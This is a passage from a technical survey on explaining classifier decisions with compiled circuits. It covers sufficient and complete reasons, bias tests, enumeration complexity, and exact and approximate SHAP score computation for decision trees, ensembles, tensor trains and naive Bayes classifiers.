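| compas | 46 | 300 | 149 | 22 | 0.309 | 0.037 | 5.63 |
| parity5+5 | 10 | 427 | 101 | 10 | 0.056 | 0.001 | 18.64 |
| promoters | 334 | 38 | 24 | 5 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 57.72 |
| tic-tac-toe | 27 | 179 | 109 | 15 | 0.096 | 0.034 | 7.38 |

The slowest instance in any dataset took 0.914 seconds with d-DNNF and 0.142 seconds with SDDs. The SDDs had about half as many nodes on average. They were also canonical, which means an inconsistent or valid SDD is a single node, so testing for either takes constant time. Conditioning a canonical SDD can be slow in the worst case, but this was never a problem in the experiments.

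These results are good evidence that the on-line phase is fast on small circuits. They provide little evidence about compilation, because the measured times exclude it and a decision tree is already almost a d-DNNF circuit. A random forest trained on the same data could need a much larger circuit. The explanations also refer to yes/no features that Huang and colleagues created from the original categories, so one original feature can appear several times in a reason.

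### Queries as combinations of operations

Audemard and colleagues gave a more general recipe in their 2020 paper. They express each query as a sequence of operations from the knowledge compilation map. Any language that performs those operations in polynomial time can then answer the query in polynomial time, or list its answers with a polynomial delay between them. They do this for 14 queries, all of which are NP-hard on unrestricted circuits. Six of them are:

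| Query | Operations |
|---|---|
| Find one sufficient reason | Conditioning, forgetting, implicant test |
| List the minimum-cardinality explanations | Conditioning, optimisation, enumeration |
| List the nearest counterfactuals | Conditioning, optimisation, enumeration |
| Do all instances in a class have this feature? | Conditioning, consistency |
| Count the instances in a class | Conditioning, counting |
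| Is this feature irrelevant to a class? | Conditioning, forgetting, equivalence |

The method starts from a circuit that has variables for the outputs as well as the features. For the neuron, this circuit would represent y ⇔ [A + B − C ≥ 1], where y is the output. Conditioning on y = 1 gives a circuit for the positive instances, and conditioning on y = 0 gives one for the negative instances. This avoids negating a circuit, but the compiler has to represent both decisions, which can take more space than representing one.

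To find the minimum-cardinality explanations of a positive instance, the program conditions on y = 1 and on every feature that is 0 in the instance. It then lists the satisfying assignments that set the fewest remaining features to 1. The instance 111 has no features set to 0, so the program conditions only on y = 1. The positive instances are 010, 100, 110 and 111, and the program returns 010 and 100 because each has only one feature set to 1.

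To find counterfactuals, the program conditions on the opposite output and adds 1 to the distance for each feature that differs from the instance. The negative instances 000, 011 and 101 each differ from 110 in two features, and 001 differs in three, so the program returns the first three. If some features are harder to change than others, a user can give them higher weights without recompiling.

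DNNF circuits support both of these queries. Shih and colleagues had shown that the minimum-cardinality query is tractable on OBDDs, and the recipe extends this to DNNF circuits, which are more succinct than OBDDs.

The conditions in the table are sufficient but not always necessary. For example, Huang and colleagues' algorithm for finding a sufficient reason doesn't need forgetting when the circuit's only variables are features.

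### Variables that are not features

Encodings with auxiliary variables, such as those for the trees' votes in a random forest, need more care because these variables interfere with the implicant test. In Audemard and colleagues' example, the encoding of a three-tree forest that sorts fruit into three classes has nine auxiliary variables and only three features.

Suppose an encoding of the neuron has a variable z that is 1 exactly when A and B are both 1. The values A = 1 and C = 0 still guarantee a positive decision. But after conditioning on them and on y = 1, the circuit is true for only two of the four assignments to B and z, 00 and 11, because the other two give z the wrong value. An ordinary validity test would therefore fail, and the greedy algorithm would keep B = 0 unnecessarily. Forgetting z leaves a circuit that is true for both values of B, so the test succeeds.

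Neither DNNF nor d-DNNF circuits offer both fast forgetting and a fast implicant test. Audemard and colleagues solve this problem by using decision-DNNF circuits. Their program replaces each decision on an auxiliary variable with a plain or-gate. The features determine every auxiliary variable, so at most one of the two branches can be true for a given instance. The or-gate is therefore still deterministic, and the result is a d-DNNF circuit.

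To find a single sufficient reason, a program can also keep the auxiliary variables and test candidate values by conditioning on them and on the opposite output, then checking consistency. If no satisfying assignment remains, no instance with those values gets the opposite decision. For example, conditioning on A = 1, C = 0 and y = 0 leaves no satisfying assignment, whatever z is. This test also works on a DNNF circuit.

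Forgetting is harder to avoid when the answer is itself a formula, since that formula should mention only features.

### One formula for all the reasons

A decision may have exponentially many sufficient reasons, so listing them one by one can take a long time. Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, proposed representing them all in a single formula, the *complete reason*. This formula contains only the instance's own feature values, joined by "and" and "or". It is the weakest such formula that implies the decision, meaning the one that is true for the most instances.

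For the instance 100, the available literals are A, ¬B and ¬C, and the complete reason is A ∧ ¬C. For 110 it is

(A ∧ B) ∨ (A ∧ ¬C) ∨ (B ∧ ¬C)

The prime implicants of the complete reason are the sufficient reasons. Its *prime implicates*, the shortest clauses it implies, correspond to the contrastive reasons. For 100, the prime implicates are the literals A and ¬C, so the contrastive reasons are {A} and {C}. For 110, they are A ∨ B, A ∨ ¬C and B ∨ ¬C. To reverse the decision for 110, the applicant has to change both features in at least one of these clauses, which makes that clause false.

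In the 2020 paper, a "necessary reason" is the only sufficient reason for a decision. Darwiche later used the term more broadly, for contrastive reasons.

On an OR-decomposable circuit, the complete reason takes one sweep. The program replaces every literal that disagrees with the instance by "false" and leaves the others alone. The neuron has the OR-decomposable form

(A ∨ B) ∧ (A ∨ ¬C) ∧ (B ∨ ¬C)

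For the instance 100, the program replaces B with "false". This leaves A ∧ (A ∨ ¬C) ∧ ¬C, which simplifies to A ∧ ¬C.

The same replacement can give too strong a formula on other circuits. The formula [¬C ∧ (A ∨ (¬A ∧ B))] ∨ [C ∧ A ∧ B] also represents the neuron, but its top gate has ¬C on one side and C on the other. For the instance 110, replacing ¬A and C by "false" leaves ¬C ∧ A, which misses the sufficient reasons {A = 1, B = 1} and {B = 1, C = 0}.

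Darwiche and Hirth solve this problem for decision-DNNF circuits, including OBDDs, by adding an input to each decision gate. The gate (X ∧ μ) ∨ (¬X ∧ ν) becomes

(X ∧ μ) ∨ (¬X ∧ ν) ∨ (μ ∧ ν)

The new input covers the cases where the decision is the same whatever the value of X. It doesn't change the function, but it allows a reason to omit X. The program then replaces the disagreeing literals with "false" as before.

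In the neuron's OBDD, the B node reached with A = 1 represents B ∨ (¬B ∧ ¬C). For the instance 100, replacing B by "false" would leave ¬B ∧ ¬C, which includes ¬B even though B = 0 doesn't matter. The added input, "true" ∧ ¬C, makes the node (¬B ∧ ¬C) ∨ ¬C, which simplifies to ¬C. Combining this with A at the root gives A ∧ ¬C.

Both steps take linear time. The two methods are closely related, because every decision gate is equivalent to (¬X ∨ μ) ∧ (X ∨ ν). Since X occurs in neither μ nor ν, rewriting all the gates this way makes the circuit OR-decomposable.

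The program needs a circuit for the decision the instance received. OBDDs and SDDs are easy to negate, but according to *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (2022), with decision-DNNF the user has to compile one circuit for each class.

### Using the complete reason without listing its parts

A complete reason contains each variable with only one sign, so it is *monotone*. A program can check in linear time whether a monotone circuit is satisfiable or valid, even if the circuit is not decomposable. It can therefore answer questions about all the sufficient reasons at once. For example, A = 1 is in every sufficient reason exactly when setting A to false leaves the complete reason with no satisfying assignment.

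Darwiche and Hirth use such checks to look for bias. They call a decision biased if changing only protected features, such as sex or place of origin, could reverse it. A decision is biased exactly when every sufficient reason for it contains a protected feature. To test this, a program replaces the unprotected literals in the complete reason with "true" and checks whether the result is valid. If it isn't, the decision is biased.

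One example is a college admissions classifier in which coming from a rich hometown is the protected feature. One applicant, Scott, has four sufficient reasons for admission. All four include the rich hometown, and he would have been rejected without it. Another applicant, Robin, has five sufficient reasons. Two of them don't include the hometown, so this decision is unbiased, but the other three do, which proves that the classifier makes a biased decision about some other applicant.

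A program that finds only some of the sufficient reasons for a decision can make an unbiased decision look biased. Darwiche and Hirth point out that Shih and colleagues' original algorithm may miss sufficient reasons because it looks for only enough prime implicants to represent the function. For the classifier (X ∧ Z) ∨ (Y ∧ ¬Z) and the instance X = Y = Z = 1, it may return {X, Z} and miss {X, Y}. If Z is protected, the decision would then look biased, even though changing Z does not reverse it.

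When features have more than two values, the complete reason can be less informative. Darwiche describes a classifier that splits age and body mass index (BMI) into intervals. For a person aged 42 with a BMI of 28, the complete reason is that the age is at least 40 and the BMI is between 27 and 30, which only repeats the person's own intervals. Darwiche therefore also defines a *general reason*, which may contain any condition on a feature that the instance satisfies. For this person, the general reason is that either the age is at least 18 and the BMI at least 27, or the age is at least 40 and the BMI at least 25. For Boolean features, the complete and general reasons are the same.

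### Finding a smallest reason

The greedy algorithm returns a reason from which nothing can be dropped, but a shorter one may exist. Suppose a bank approves applicants who have a guarantor, or who have both a job and savings. For an applicant with all three, testing the guarantor first gives the reason {job, savings}, while testing it last gives {guarantor}. Some order always leads to a smallest reason, but there are too many to try them all.

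Finding a smallest sufficient reason remains NP-hard after compilation, even on decision trees and OBDDs. *Efficient Explanations for Knowledge Compilation Languages* (Huang, Izza and colleagues, 2021) credits Barceló and colleagues (2020) with several NP-hardness results for this problem.

Finding a smallest contrastive reason is much easier than finding a smallest sufficient reason. With Boolean features, a smallest contrastive reason consists of the features that differ between the instance and a nearest counterfactual, so optimisation on a DNNF circuit for the opposite decision finds it in polynomial time. This requires finding only one instance with the other output, whereas a smallest sufficient reason must share a feature with every contrastive reason, and there may be exponentially many of those.

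A related problem is to find values for a chosen set of features that guarantee a decision. A bank might ask whether any combination of income and employment guarantees approval, whatever the other features are. De Colnet and Marquis (2023), in *On the Complexity of Enumerating Prime Implicants from Decision-DNNF Circuits*, show that this problem is NP-hard even for decision trees when the set of features is part of the input. For a particular applicant, the values are already known, so a single implicant test is enough.

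### Listing every sufficient reason

The list may be exponentially long, so enumeration algorithms are usually judged by whether they run in *output-polynomial* time, meaning time polynomial in the combined length of the input and the list. De Colnet and Marquis use this standard to compare listing all the prime implicants of a decision-DNNF circuit with listing only those that agree with a given instance, which are the sufficient reasons for the decision on that instance. The second list is shorter but seems harder to produce.

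One algorithm enumerates the circuit's prime implicants, returning any k of them in time polynomial in k and the size of the circuit. The simplest method, which computes a list of prime implicants at each gate from the bottom of the circuit up, is also output-polynomial. This is because a gate never has fewer prime implicants than any of its inputs, so no intermediate list is longer than the final one.

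Lists of sufficient reasons can shrink as a program works its way up the circuit. In one of de Colnet and Marquis's examples, a gate has two sufficient reasons for the instance, while the gate above it has only one. A program could therefore spend a long time building large lists and then discard most of them.

De Colnet and Marquis showed that an output-polynomial algorithm for sufficient reasons, on either OBDDs or decision trees, would make it possible to list all minimal transversals of a hypergraph in output-polynomial time. A hypergraph is a collection of sets, and a *minimal transversal* is a minimal set that shares an element with each of them. Whether minimal transversals could be listed in output-polynomial time had been an open question for decades, so the result does not rule out such an algorithm for sufficient reasons.

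*An ETH-based quasipolynomial lower bound for Dualization* (October 2026) notes that such an algorithm exists exactly when *duality testing*, which checks whether a given list of minimal transversals is complete, can be done in polynomial time. *Unconditional Lower Bounds for the Fredman–Khachiyan Algorithms for Monotone Boolean Duality Testing* (October 2026) reports that Kobayashi, Kurita and Wasa have ruled out polynomial-time duality testing under the Exponential Time Hypothesis. This hypothesis is stronger than P ≠ NP and holds that deciding whether a formula with three-literal clauses is satisfiable takes exponential time in the number of variables.

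If the hypothesis is true, this implies, together with de Colnet and Marquis's reduction, that no output-polynomial algorithm lists all sufficient reasons on OBDDs or decision trees. The evidence against such an algorithm is stronger than it was when they wrote, but it still depends on the hypothesis.

A program can write the complete reason for a decision tree's decision as a short CNF in polynomial time. A known algorithm then lists the sufficient reasons in quasipolynomial time, which is not far above polynomial. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, no instance had more than 34 sufficient reasons, so listing them all was easy.

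### Reasons that hold for most instances

Even a smallest sufficient reason may be too long for a person to use. One response is to drop the full guarantee. *Computing Probabilistic Explanations for ML Models* (Ordyniak, Rychlicki and Szeider, 2026) studies *probabilistic reasons*, which must lead to the same decision for at least a fraction γ of the ways to fill in the other features. With γ = 1, these are ordinary sufficient reasons. With γ = 3/4, A = 1 alone explains the neuron's decision on 100, because three of the four instances with A = 1 are positive.

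A d-DNNF circuit makes it easy to check such a reason. The program conditions the circuit on the chosen values, counts the satisfying assignments and compares their share with γ. Finding a reason is harder. The greedy algorithm no longer works properly, because adding a value can lower the share of positive instances. For example, adding B = 0 to A = 1 lowers it from 3/4 to 1/2.

Suppose the program tests the values of 100 in the order A, C, B with γ = 3/4. It keeps A = 1, because the share without it is 1/2. It also keeps C = 0, because A = 1 and B = 0 together have a share of 1/2. It then drops B = 0 and returns {A = 1, C = 0}, although A = 1 alone would have been enough. A second pass would shorten the reason here, but for some classifiers a program has to drop several values at once to reach a shorter reason.

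Finding a smallest probabilistic reason is at least as hard as finding a smallest exact one, because an exact reason is a probabilistic reason with γ = 1. Ordyniak and colleagues show that the problem is still fixed-parameter tractable for decision trees, decision lists and decision sets, with the same parameters as for exact reasons. Proving this required new methods because the algorithm must count instances, not only check whether an exception exists.

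The algorithm expresses the number of instances with a given output as a weighted sum of simple counts. For a decision tree, for example, it can add up the instances that reach each leaf. Features that appear in the same way in all the relevant terms are interchangeable, so the program only needs to determine how many features of each type to include. The algorithm works directly on the trees and rules, and the results do not cover OBDDs or d-DNNF circuits.

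The fraction γ also treats every combination of values for the other features as equally likely. If the reason A = 1 fails only when B = 0 and C = 1, it holds for three quarters of the combinations. But if 90% of a bank's applicants with A = 1 also have B = 0 and C = 1, the reason is wrong for 90% of the people it describes.

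## How are SHAP scores computed from a compiled classifier?

A SHAP score depends on how often the classifier outputs 1 when a user knows some feature values and not others. For an instance and a set S of features, let v(S) be the expected output when the features in S have the instance's values and the rest are random. With n features, the SHAP score of feature i is

score(i) = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

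where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i. The fraction is the probability that, in a random order of the features, exactly those in S come before i.

For the neuron that outputs 1 when A + B − C ≥ 1, take the instance A = 1, B = 0, C = 0 and suppose that all eight instances are equally likely. The expected outputs are:

| Known features | None | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | All |
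|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected output | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

The fraction is 1/3 when S has no features or two, and 1/6 when it has one. The score of A = 1 is therefore

1/3 × 1/4 + 1/6 × 1/4 + 1/6 × 1/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/3

The same calculation gives the other two scores found earlier, −1/6 for B = 0 and 1/3 for C = 0. For every classifier, the scores add up to the actual output minus the expected output (here 1 − 1/2), because revealing all the features, in any order, changes the expected output to the actual one.

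The formula uses v(S) for all 2ⁿ sets of features. Computing each v(S) takes one sweep of the d-DNNF circuit, so computing them all separately takes 2ⁿ sweeps, which is far too many when n is large.

### Grouping the sets by size

The fraction in the formula depends only on the size of S, so a program needs only the total of v(S) over all sets S of each size. *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2021) gives an algorithm that computes these totals in polynomial time on any deterministic and decomposable circuit.

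For a gate with m variables below it, the program stores a list of m + 1 numbers. Entry k is the sum of the gate's expected values over all sets of k known variables. The program fills in the lists from the bottom of the circuit up:

- At a variable, entry 0 is the probability that the variable is 1, and entry 1 is its value in the instance.
- At a negation, entry k is the number of sets of size k minus entry k of the input.
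- At an or-gate, the program adds the lists of the inputs. This is correct because at most one input can be true at a time.
- At an and-gate, entry k is the sum of all products of entry i from one input and entry j from the other with i + j = k. This operation is called a *convolution*. It is correct because the inputs share no variables, so a set of k variables splits into i from one side and j from the other in exactly one way.

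The rule for or-gates assumes that all of a gate's inputs contain the same variables. Smoothing the circuit would ensure this but could make it n times larger, so the faster version of the algorithm corrects the lists with binomial coefficients instead.

To find the score of a feature x, the program computes the lists for two conditioned circuits, one with x = 1 and one with x = 0. If their top gates have the entries γₖ and δₖ, the score is

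(e − p) × Σ k! (n − k − 1)! / n! × (γₖ − δₖ)

where e is the value of x in the instance and p is the probability that x is 1.

For the score of A in the instance 100, setting A = 0 reduces the neuron to B ∧ ¬C. The list for B is (1/2, 0) and the list for ¬C is (1/2, 1). Their convolution has the entries 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, then 1/2 × 1 + 0 × 1/2 = 1/2, then 0 × 1 = 0. Setting A = 1 reduces the neuron to B ∨ (¬B ∧ ¬C), which gives the other list:

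| Number of known features | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With A = 1 | 3/4 | 3/2 | 1 |
| With A = 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Difference | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| Fraction in the formula | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/3 |

Since e − p = 1/2, the score is 1/2 × (1/6 + 1/6 + 1/3) = 1/3, as before.

If each arithmetic operation takes constant time, computing one score takes O(|C| × n²) time, where |C| is the number of edges in the circuit. The factor n² comes from the convolutions. For 256 features and a million edges, the bound is about 7 × 10¹⁰ steps for one score and 2 × 10¹³ for all 256. Most gates have far fewer than 256 variables below them, so the actual number of steps should be much lower. Even so, computing SHAP scores takes more steps than finding a sufficient reason, which takes a few hundred million on a circuit of that size.

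The algorithm also works for features with more than two values if the circuit has inputs such as "blood type = O" instead of variables. According to Arenas and colleagues, Bertossi and León later ran it on a compiled binary neural network.

The and-gate rule multiplies expected values, which is correct only if the features are independent. Each feature can still have its own probability. Suppose C = 1 has probability 1/4 instead of 1/2. For the same classifier and applicant, the score of C = 0 falls from 1/3 to 1/6, while the score of A = 1 rises from 16/48 to 17/48. C = 0 is now more common, so learning it changes the expected output less. Someone who quotes a SHAP score therefore also has to say which population it refers to.

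### Scores and expected outputs

Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020) proved a more general result at about the same time in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*. When features are independent, computing SHAP scores is as hard as computing expected outputs, up to a polynomial factor. This holds for every function computable in polynomial time, compiled or not.

One direction holds because the expected output is the actual output minus the sum of the scores. Anyone who can compute the scores can therefore compute the expected output.

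For the other direction, suppose a program can compute expected outputs but cannot look inside the classifier. It needs the totals v₀, v₁, …, where vₖ is the sum of v(S) over all sets of size k. It chooses a number z and changes the probability of each of the instance's feature values from p to (p + z)/(1 + z). This has the same effect as revealing each feature at random with probability z/(1 + z). With m features, the new expected output multiplied by (1 + z)ᵐ equals

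v₀ + z v₁ + z² v₂ + … + zᵐ vₘ

Repeating this for m + 1 values of z gives enough linear equations to find all the totals.

For the neuron with A = 1, two features remain. The original probabilities give v₀ = 3/4. Setting z = 1 makes the probabilities of B = 0 and C = 0 both 3/4. The expected output is then 13/16, so v₀ + v₁ + v₂ = 13/4. Setting z = 2 makes the expected output 31/36, so v₀ + 2v₁ + 4v₂ = 31/4. Solving these equations gives v₁ = 3/2 and v₂ = 1, which match the table above.

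One score needs about 2n expected outputs, each taking one linear sweep on a d-DNNF circuit. For a large circuit this can take fewer steps than the convolutions, but equations of this kind magnify rounding errors, so the program has to calculate with exact fractions. Linear TreeSHAP, a method for decision trees that also uses polynomials, has similar numerical instability, according to *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026).

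The equivalence shows that SHAP scores are tractable for linear regression, decision trees, sums of decision trees, OBDDs and d-DNNF circuits. The scores are #P-hard to compute for general CNF and DNF formulas, because when all assignments are equally likely, the expected output is the fraction that satisfy the formula.

SHAP scores are also hard to compute for logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers in common use. Van den Broeck and colleagues prove that computing its expected output is #P-hard even when all instances are equally likely. Here the output is the predicted probability, before it is converted to a yes or no. The result extends to neural networks with sigmoid units, since each such unit is a logistic regression.

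Arenas and colleagues use the link with counting to show that the circuit algorithm needs circuits to be both decomposable and deterministic. De Morgan's laws can replace every and-gate with or-gates and negations, which makes any circuit trivially decomposable, since it has no and-gates left. They can also replace every or-gate, which makes the circuit trivially deterministic. If either property alone were enough to compute SHAP scores efficiently, a program could efficiently count the satisfying assignments of any circuit. A DNNF circuit, which is decomposable but may not be deterministic, is therefore not enough for SHAP scores unless counting is easy.

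The equivalence does not extend to all uses of the Shapley value. *The Importance of Parameters in Ranking Functions* (2026) uses the equivalence to prove that SHAP scores are hard to compute for certain ranking functions, but needs separate proofs for Shapley values in other games.

### Features that depend on each other

Variants of SHAP differ in how they fill in the unknown features. *Conditional* SHAP draws them from their distribution given the known values, while *interventional* SHAP ignores the known values when drawing them. *Baseline* SHAP takes them from one fixed reference instance. If the features are independent, the conditional and interventional scores are the same.

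Suppose a classifier outputs the value of X and ignores Y, but X and Y are always equal in the population, with each value equally likely. For the instance X = 1, Y = 1, learning Y = 1 also reveals X, so the conditional score is 1/4 for each feature. The interventional scores are 1/2 for X and 0 for Y. A bank would want the interventional scores to find out what its classifier responds to, but the conditional scores may be more useful for finding out what its decisions reveal about applicants.

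Conditional scores can be intractable even for very simple classifiers. Van den Broeck and colleagues consider a classifier that outputs the value of a single feature, with instances drawn from a naive Bayes distribution, where all the other features depend on one common feature and are otherwise independent. Deciding whether that feature's score exceeds a given number is NP-hard. Compiling the classifier cannot help, because the difficulty comes entirely from the distribution. However, the distribution is part of the input in this proof, so preprocessing a fixed distribution might still help.

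Conditional scores are also #P-hard to compute for *empirical distributions*, which consist of the rows of a dataset. Computing the expected output takes only one pass over the data, so the equivalence fails here too. TreeSHAP, the best-known algorithm for decision trees, was described in 2020 as computing conditional scores in polynomial time, but Van den Broeck and colleagues give an example where it gets them wrong. They also show that no correction can make it both exact and fast unless #P-hard counting problems can be solved in polynomial time, because a small tree can represent any dataset.

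Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, compare the three variants across several kinds of classifier. Some of the results are:

| Classifier | Baseline | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, sum of trees or linear regression | Polynomial | Polynomial | Polynomial for independent features, NP-hard for empirical distributions |
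| Vote of many trees | NP-hard | #P-hard, even for independent features | #P-hard, even for independent features |
| Neural network with sigmoid units | Not polynomial unless P = coNP | NP-hard | NP-hard |

The polynomial-time results for interventional scores cover empirical distributions and *hidden Markov* distributions, in which an unobserved state changes from one feature to the next and influences each feature.

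The first two rows differ in how the trees' outputs are combined. SHAP scores are additive, so if an ensemble sums its trees' outputs, a program can compute the scores for each tree separately and add them. This doesn't work for a vote, because the decision changes only when the total crosses a threshold. Marzouk and colleagues prove that computing SHAP scores is hard for forests that vote by building a forest from a CNF formula with m clauses and an extra feature x. One tree per clause votes 1 if the clause is true and x = 1, and another m − 1 trees always vote 0. The forest then outputs 1 only if every clause is true and x = 1. With an instance of all 1s and a baseline of all 0s, each choice of known features corresponds to a truth assignment, and the score of x is positive exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

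A bank that uses a boosted ensemble can therefore explain the numerical credit score quickly, but explaining the decision to approve or reject may be intractable. Compiling the thresholded classifier into a small enough d-DNNF circuit would make the SHAP scores for the decision tractable too.

A compiled circuit can also handle a background dataset with dependent features, if interventional scores are acceptable. The program runs the circuit algorithm once for each row of the dataset, with every probability set to 0 or 1 to match the row. It then averages the results, since an interventional score is the average of the baseline scores over all rows. The running time is proportional to the number of applicants times the number of background rows, which can be too long for large datasets.

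### Approximating the scores

When exact counting is too slow, an approximate count may be enough. For DNF formulas, a randomised algorithm can estimate the number of satisfying assignments to within any chosen percentage in polynomial time. Arenas and colleagues prove that no such algorithm exists for the SHAP scores of DNF formulas, unless randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP in polynomial time.

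A simple proof that SHAP scores are hard to approximate for DNF formulas takes a formula ψ, adds a new feature x, and considers the score of x in ψ ∨ x for an instance with x = 1. If ψ is a tautology, x never affects the output and its score is 0. Otherwise its score is positive. An estimate within, say, 50% of the true score must be 0 if the true score is 0 and positive if it is positive, so it would show whether ψ is a tautology. A harder proof gives the same result for DNFs with no negations and at most two variables per term, even though checking whether such a formula is a tautology is trivial. Under similar assumptions, even deciding which of two features has the higher score is intractable for DNFs without negations.

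These theorems concern errors relative to the size of the score, and a score can be extremely small. A bound on the absolute error is much easier to guarantee when features are independent. The program draws a random order of the features and a random instance, and records how the output changes when it replaces the feature's random value with the real one. Each change lies between −1 and 1. By a standard bound, the average of about 74,000 samples is within 0.01 of the true score with 95% probability, regardless of the number of features. That is accurate enough to identify the main features behind a decision, but not to rank features whose scores are all close to zero.

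### Tensor trains and neural networks

A Boolean classifier with n features is an array of 2ⁿ outputs. A *tensor network* represents such an array by joining many small arrays. In a *tensor train*, the small arrays form a chain, with one for each feature. Each feature's value selects a matrix from its array, and the product of the selected matrices is the output.

An OBDD is a tensor train whose matrices contain only 0s and 1s and describe the moves from one level to the next. The neuron's OBDD has two states after the test of A and three after the test of B: output 0, output 1 and "depends on C".

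Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025), in *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, prove that computing SHAP scores is #P-hard for general tensor networks but tractable for tensor trains. With a polynomial number of parallel processors, the time for a tensor train grows only as a power of log n. The feature distribution can also be a tensor train, which allows the features to be dependent. The scores are interventional, so the hardness results for conditional scores don't apply.

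Their construction is itself a kind of compilation. It combines the classifier and the distribution into a single train that represents every feature's score for every instance. To explain one instance, a program selects the matrices for that instance's values and multiplies them. However, the construction can increase the dimensions of the matrices by a factor of n².

Marzouk and colleagues also apply tensor trains to binarised neural networks, whose weights and internal values are all −1 or 1. Computing SHAP scores for these networks is #P-hard even with a single hidden layer, because one hidden layer is enough to encode any CNF formula, so limiting the number of layers does not help. Limiting the width W does help, because the time to translate a network into a tensor train grows as Rᵂ times a polynomial, where R is the largest number of active inputs that any neuron needs to fire. When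 R = 5, Rᵂ is about 10 million for a width of 10 and about 10⁷⁰ for a width of 100.

For ordinary neural networks, another option is to bound the scores without compilation. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) divides the sets of known features into groups and uses neural network verification to bound how much learning a feature's value can change the expected output within each group. For the neuron and A = 1, the change is between 1/4 and 1/2 for every set, so the score is too. If the bounds for each group are exact, splitting the sets by whether they contain B narrows the range to between 1/4 and 3/8, and splitting again on C gives 1/3.

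The bounds always converge to the exact score, but the number of groups may grow exponentially. In experiments by Boetius and colleagues, the method handled far more feature sets than earlier exact methods for neural networks, which had to go through every set. The method has to start again for each instance, whereas a compiled circuit can be reused.

### Precomputing scores for tree ensembles

Polynomial-time algorithms already exist for computing SHAP scores for sums of decision trees, but a bank with millions of applicants and a large background dataset needs something faster. In *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic*, Nadel and Wettenstein (2025) present WOODELF, an algorithm that computes interventional scores with less work by turning the trees into weighted logical formulas.

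Consider one leaf of a tree, one person and one row of background data. The known features have the person's values and the unknown ones have the row's values. At each test on the path to the leaf, there are four cases:

- If both values lead along the path, the test imposes no condition.
- If only the person's value does, the feature must be known.
- If only the row's value does, the feature must be unknown.
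- If neither does, the prediction can never reach this leaf.

In Nadel and Wettenstein's example, the path requires an age below 55, a sugar level of at least 75 and a cholesterol level below 210, and the leaf adds 4 to the prediction. The person's values are 35, 60 and 200, and the background row's values are 60, 80 and 180. The prediction reaches the leaf exactly when age is known and sugar is unknown, so the leaf's formula is 4 × (age ∧ ¬sugar).

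The Shapley values of such a formula can be computed without summing over sets. If the formula has weight *w*, *a* unnegated features and *b* negated features, each unnegated feature scores *w* / (*a* × *K*) and each negated feature scores −*w* / (*b* × *K*), where *K* is the number of ways to choose *a* items from *a* + *b*. In the example, age scores 2, sugar −2 and cholesterol 0.

A row matters to a leaf only through its *pattern*, which records which tests on the path to that leaf the row passes. A path with D tests has at most 2ᴰ patterns, however many rows there are. Before seeing any applicant, the program counts how many background rows have each pattern at each leaf. It then calculates the Shapley values for every pair of applicant pattern and background pattern, and uses the counts to average them over the background rows. It stores the averages in a table for each leaf and feature,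 with one entry per applicant pattern. To explain an applicant, the program finds the applicant's pattern at each leaf, looks up the entries for each feature, and adds them across the leaves.

The trees and the background data are thus the fixed part, and the applicant is the varying part. Nadel and Wettenstein tested the method on two large datasets with 100 trees of depth 6:

| | Fraud detection | Network intrusion |
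|---|---|---|
| Rows to explain | 472,432 | 2,984,154 |
| Background rows | 118,108 | 4,898,431 |
| Features | 397 | 127 |
| Standard SHAP package | 10 days (estimate) | 8 years (estimate) |
| Best earlier method | 245 seconds | 44 minutes |
| WOODELF on a CPU | 12 seconds | 162 seconds |
| WOODELF on a GPU | 10 seconds | 16 seconds |

On the network data, the new method's CPU time averages about 54 microseconds per explained row, including preprocessing. The standard package is slow because its running time grows with the number of rows to explain multiplied by the number of background rows, rather than with their sum as in the new method.

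The preprocessing time also contains a factor of 3ᴰ. Of the 4ᴰ possible pairs of patterns, at most 3ᴰ allow the prediction to reach the leaf, because one of the four cases at each test rules the leaf out. Nadel and Wettenstein note that older methods may therefore be faster for very deep trees or small datasets. *WOODELF-HD* (Wettenstein, Nadel and Boker, 2026) reduced the factor to 2ᴰ by exploiting regularities in the table of pairs. On the fraud dataset with trees of depth 12, the time fell from 58 minutes to under two minutes. With 50 GB of memory, the new version can handle trees of depth 21, while the original runs out beyond depth 15.

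Both versions can also compute *path-dependent* SHAP, which uses no background data. It estimates the effect of an unknown feature from the number of training rows that reached each node of the tree. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* describes this as the most widely used variant because it is fast, but notes that it can give different explanations for equivalent trees. Two banks whose trees make the same prediction for every applicant could therefore give the same applicant different scores. Their interventional scores would match if they used the same background data, because those scores depend only on that data and the trees' predictions.

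## How are linear and Bayesian network classifiers compiled?

Many simple classifiers add up a weight for each feature value and compare the total with a threshold. The neuron from the earlier sections, which outputs 1 when A + B − C ≥ 1, works this way. So does logistic regression, because although it converts the total into a probability, the probability reaches a cutoff such as 0.9 exactly when the total reaches a corresponding threshold.

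Naive Bayes classifiers take the same form when probabilities are converted to log-odds. The *log-odds* of a probability p is the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p). Each feature value has a *weight of evidence*, the logarithm of how many times more likely that value is in one class than in the other. Because the features are independent within each class, the log-odds for an instance is the prior log-odds plus the weights of its feature values.

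In the pregnancy classifier from the first section, the prior probability of pregnancy is 0.87, which is a log-odds of 1.90. The urine test is positive for 73% of pregnant patients and 10.7% of the others. A positive result therefore adds log(0.73 / 0.107) = 1.92 to the log-odds, and a negative result subtracts 1.20. The probability threshold of 0.9 is a log-odds of 2.20.

### Merging partial instances

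*Reasoning about Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Chan and Darwiche, 2003) gave an algorithm that compiles naive Bayes classifiers into ordered decision diagrams. Shi and colleagues point out that the same algorithm works for any classifier that applies a threshold to a weighted sum, including logistic regression and single neurons.

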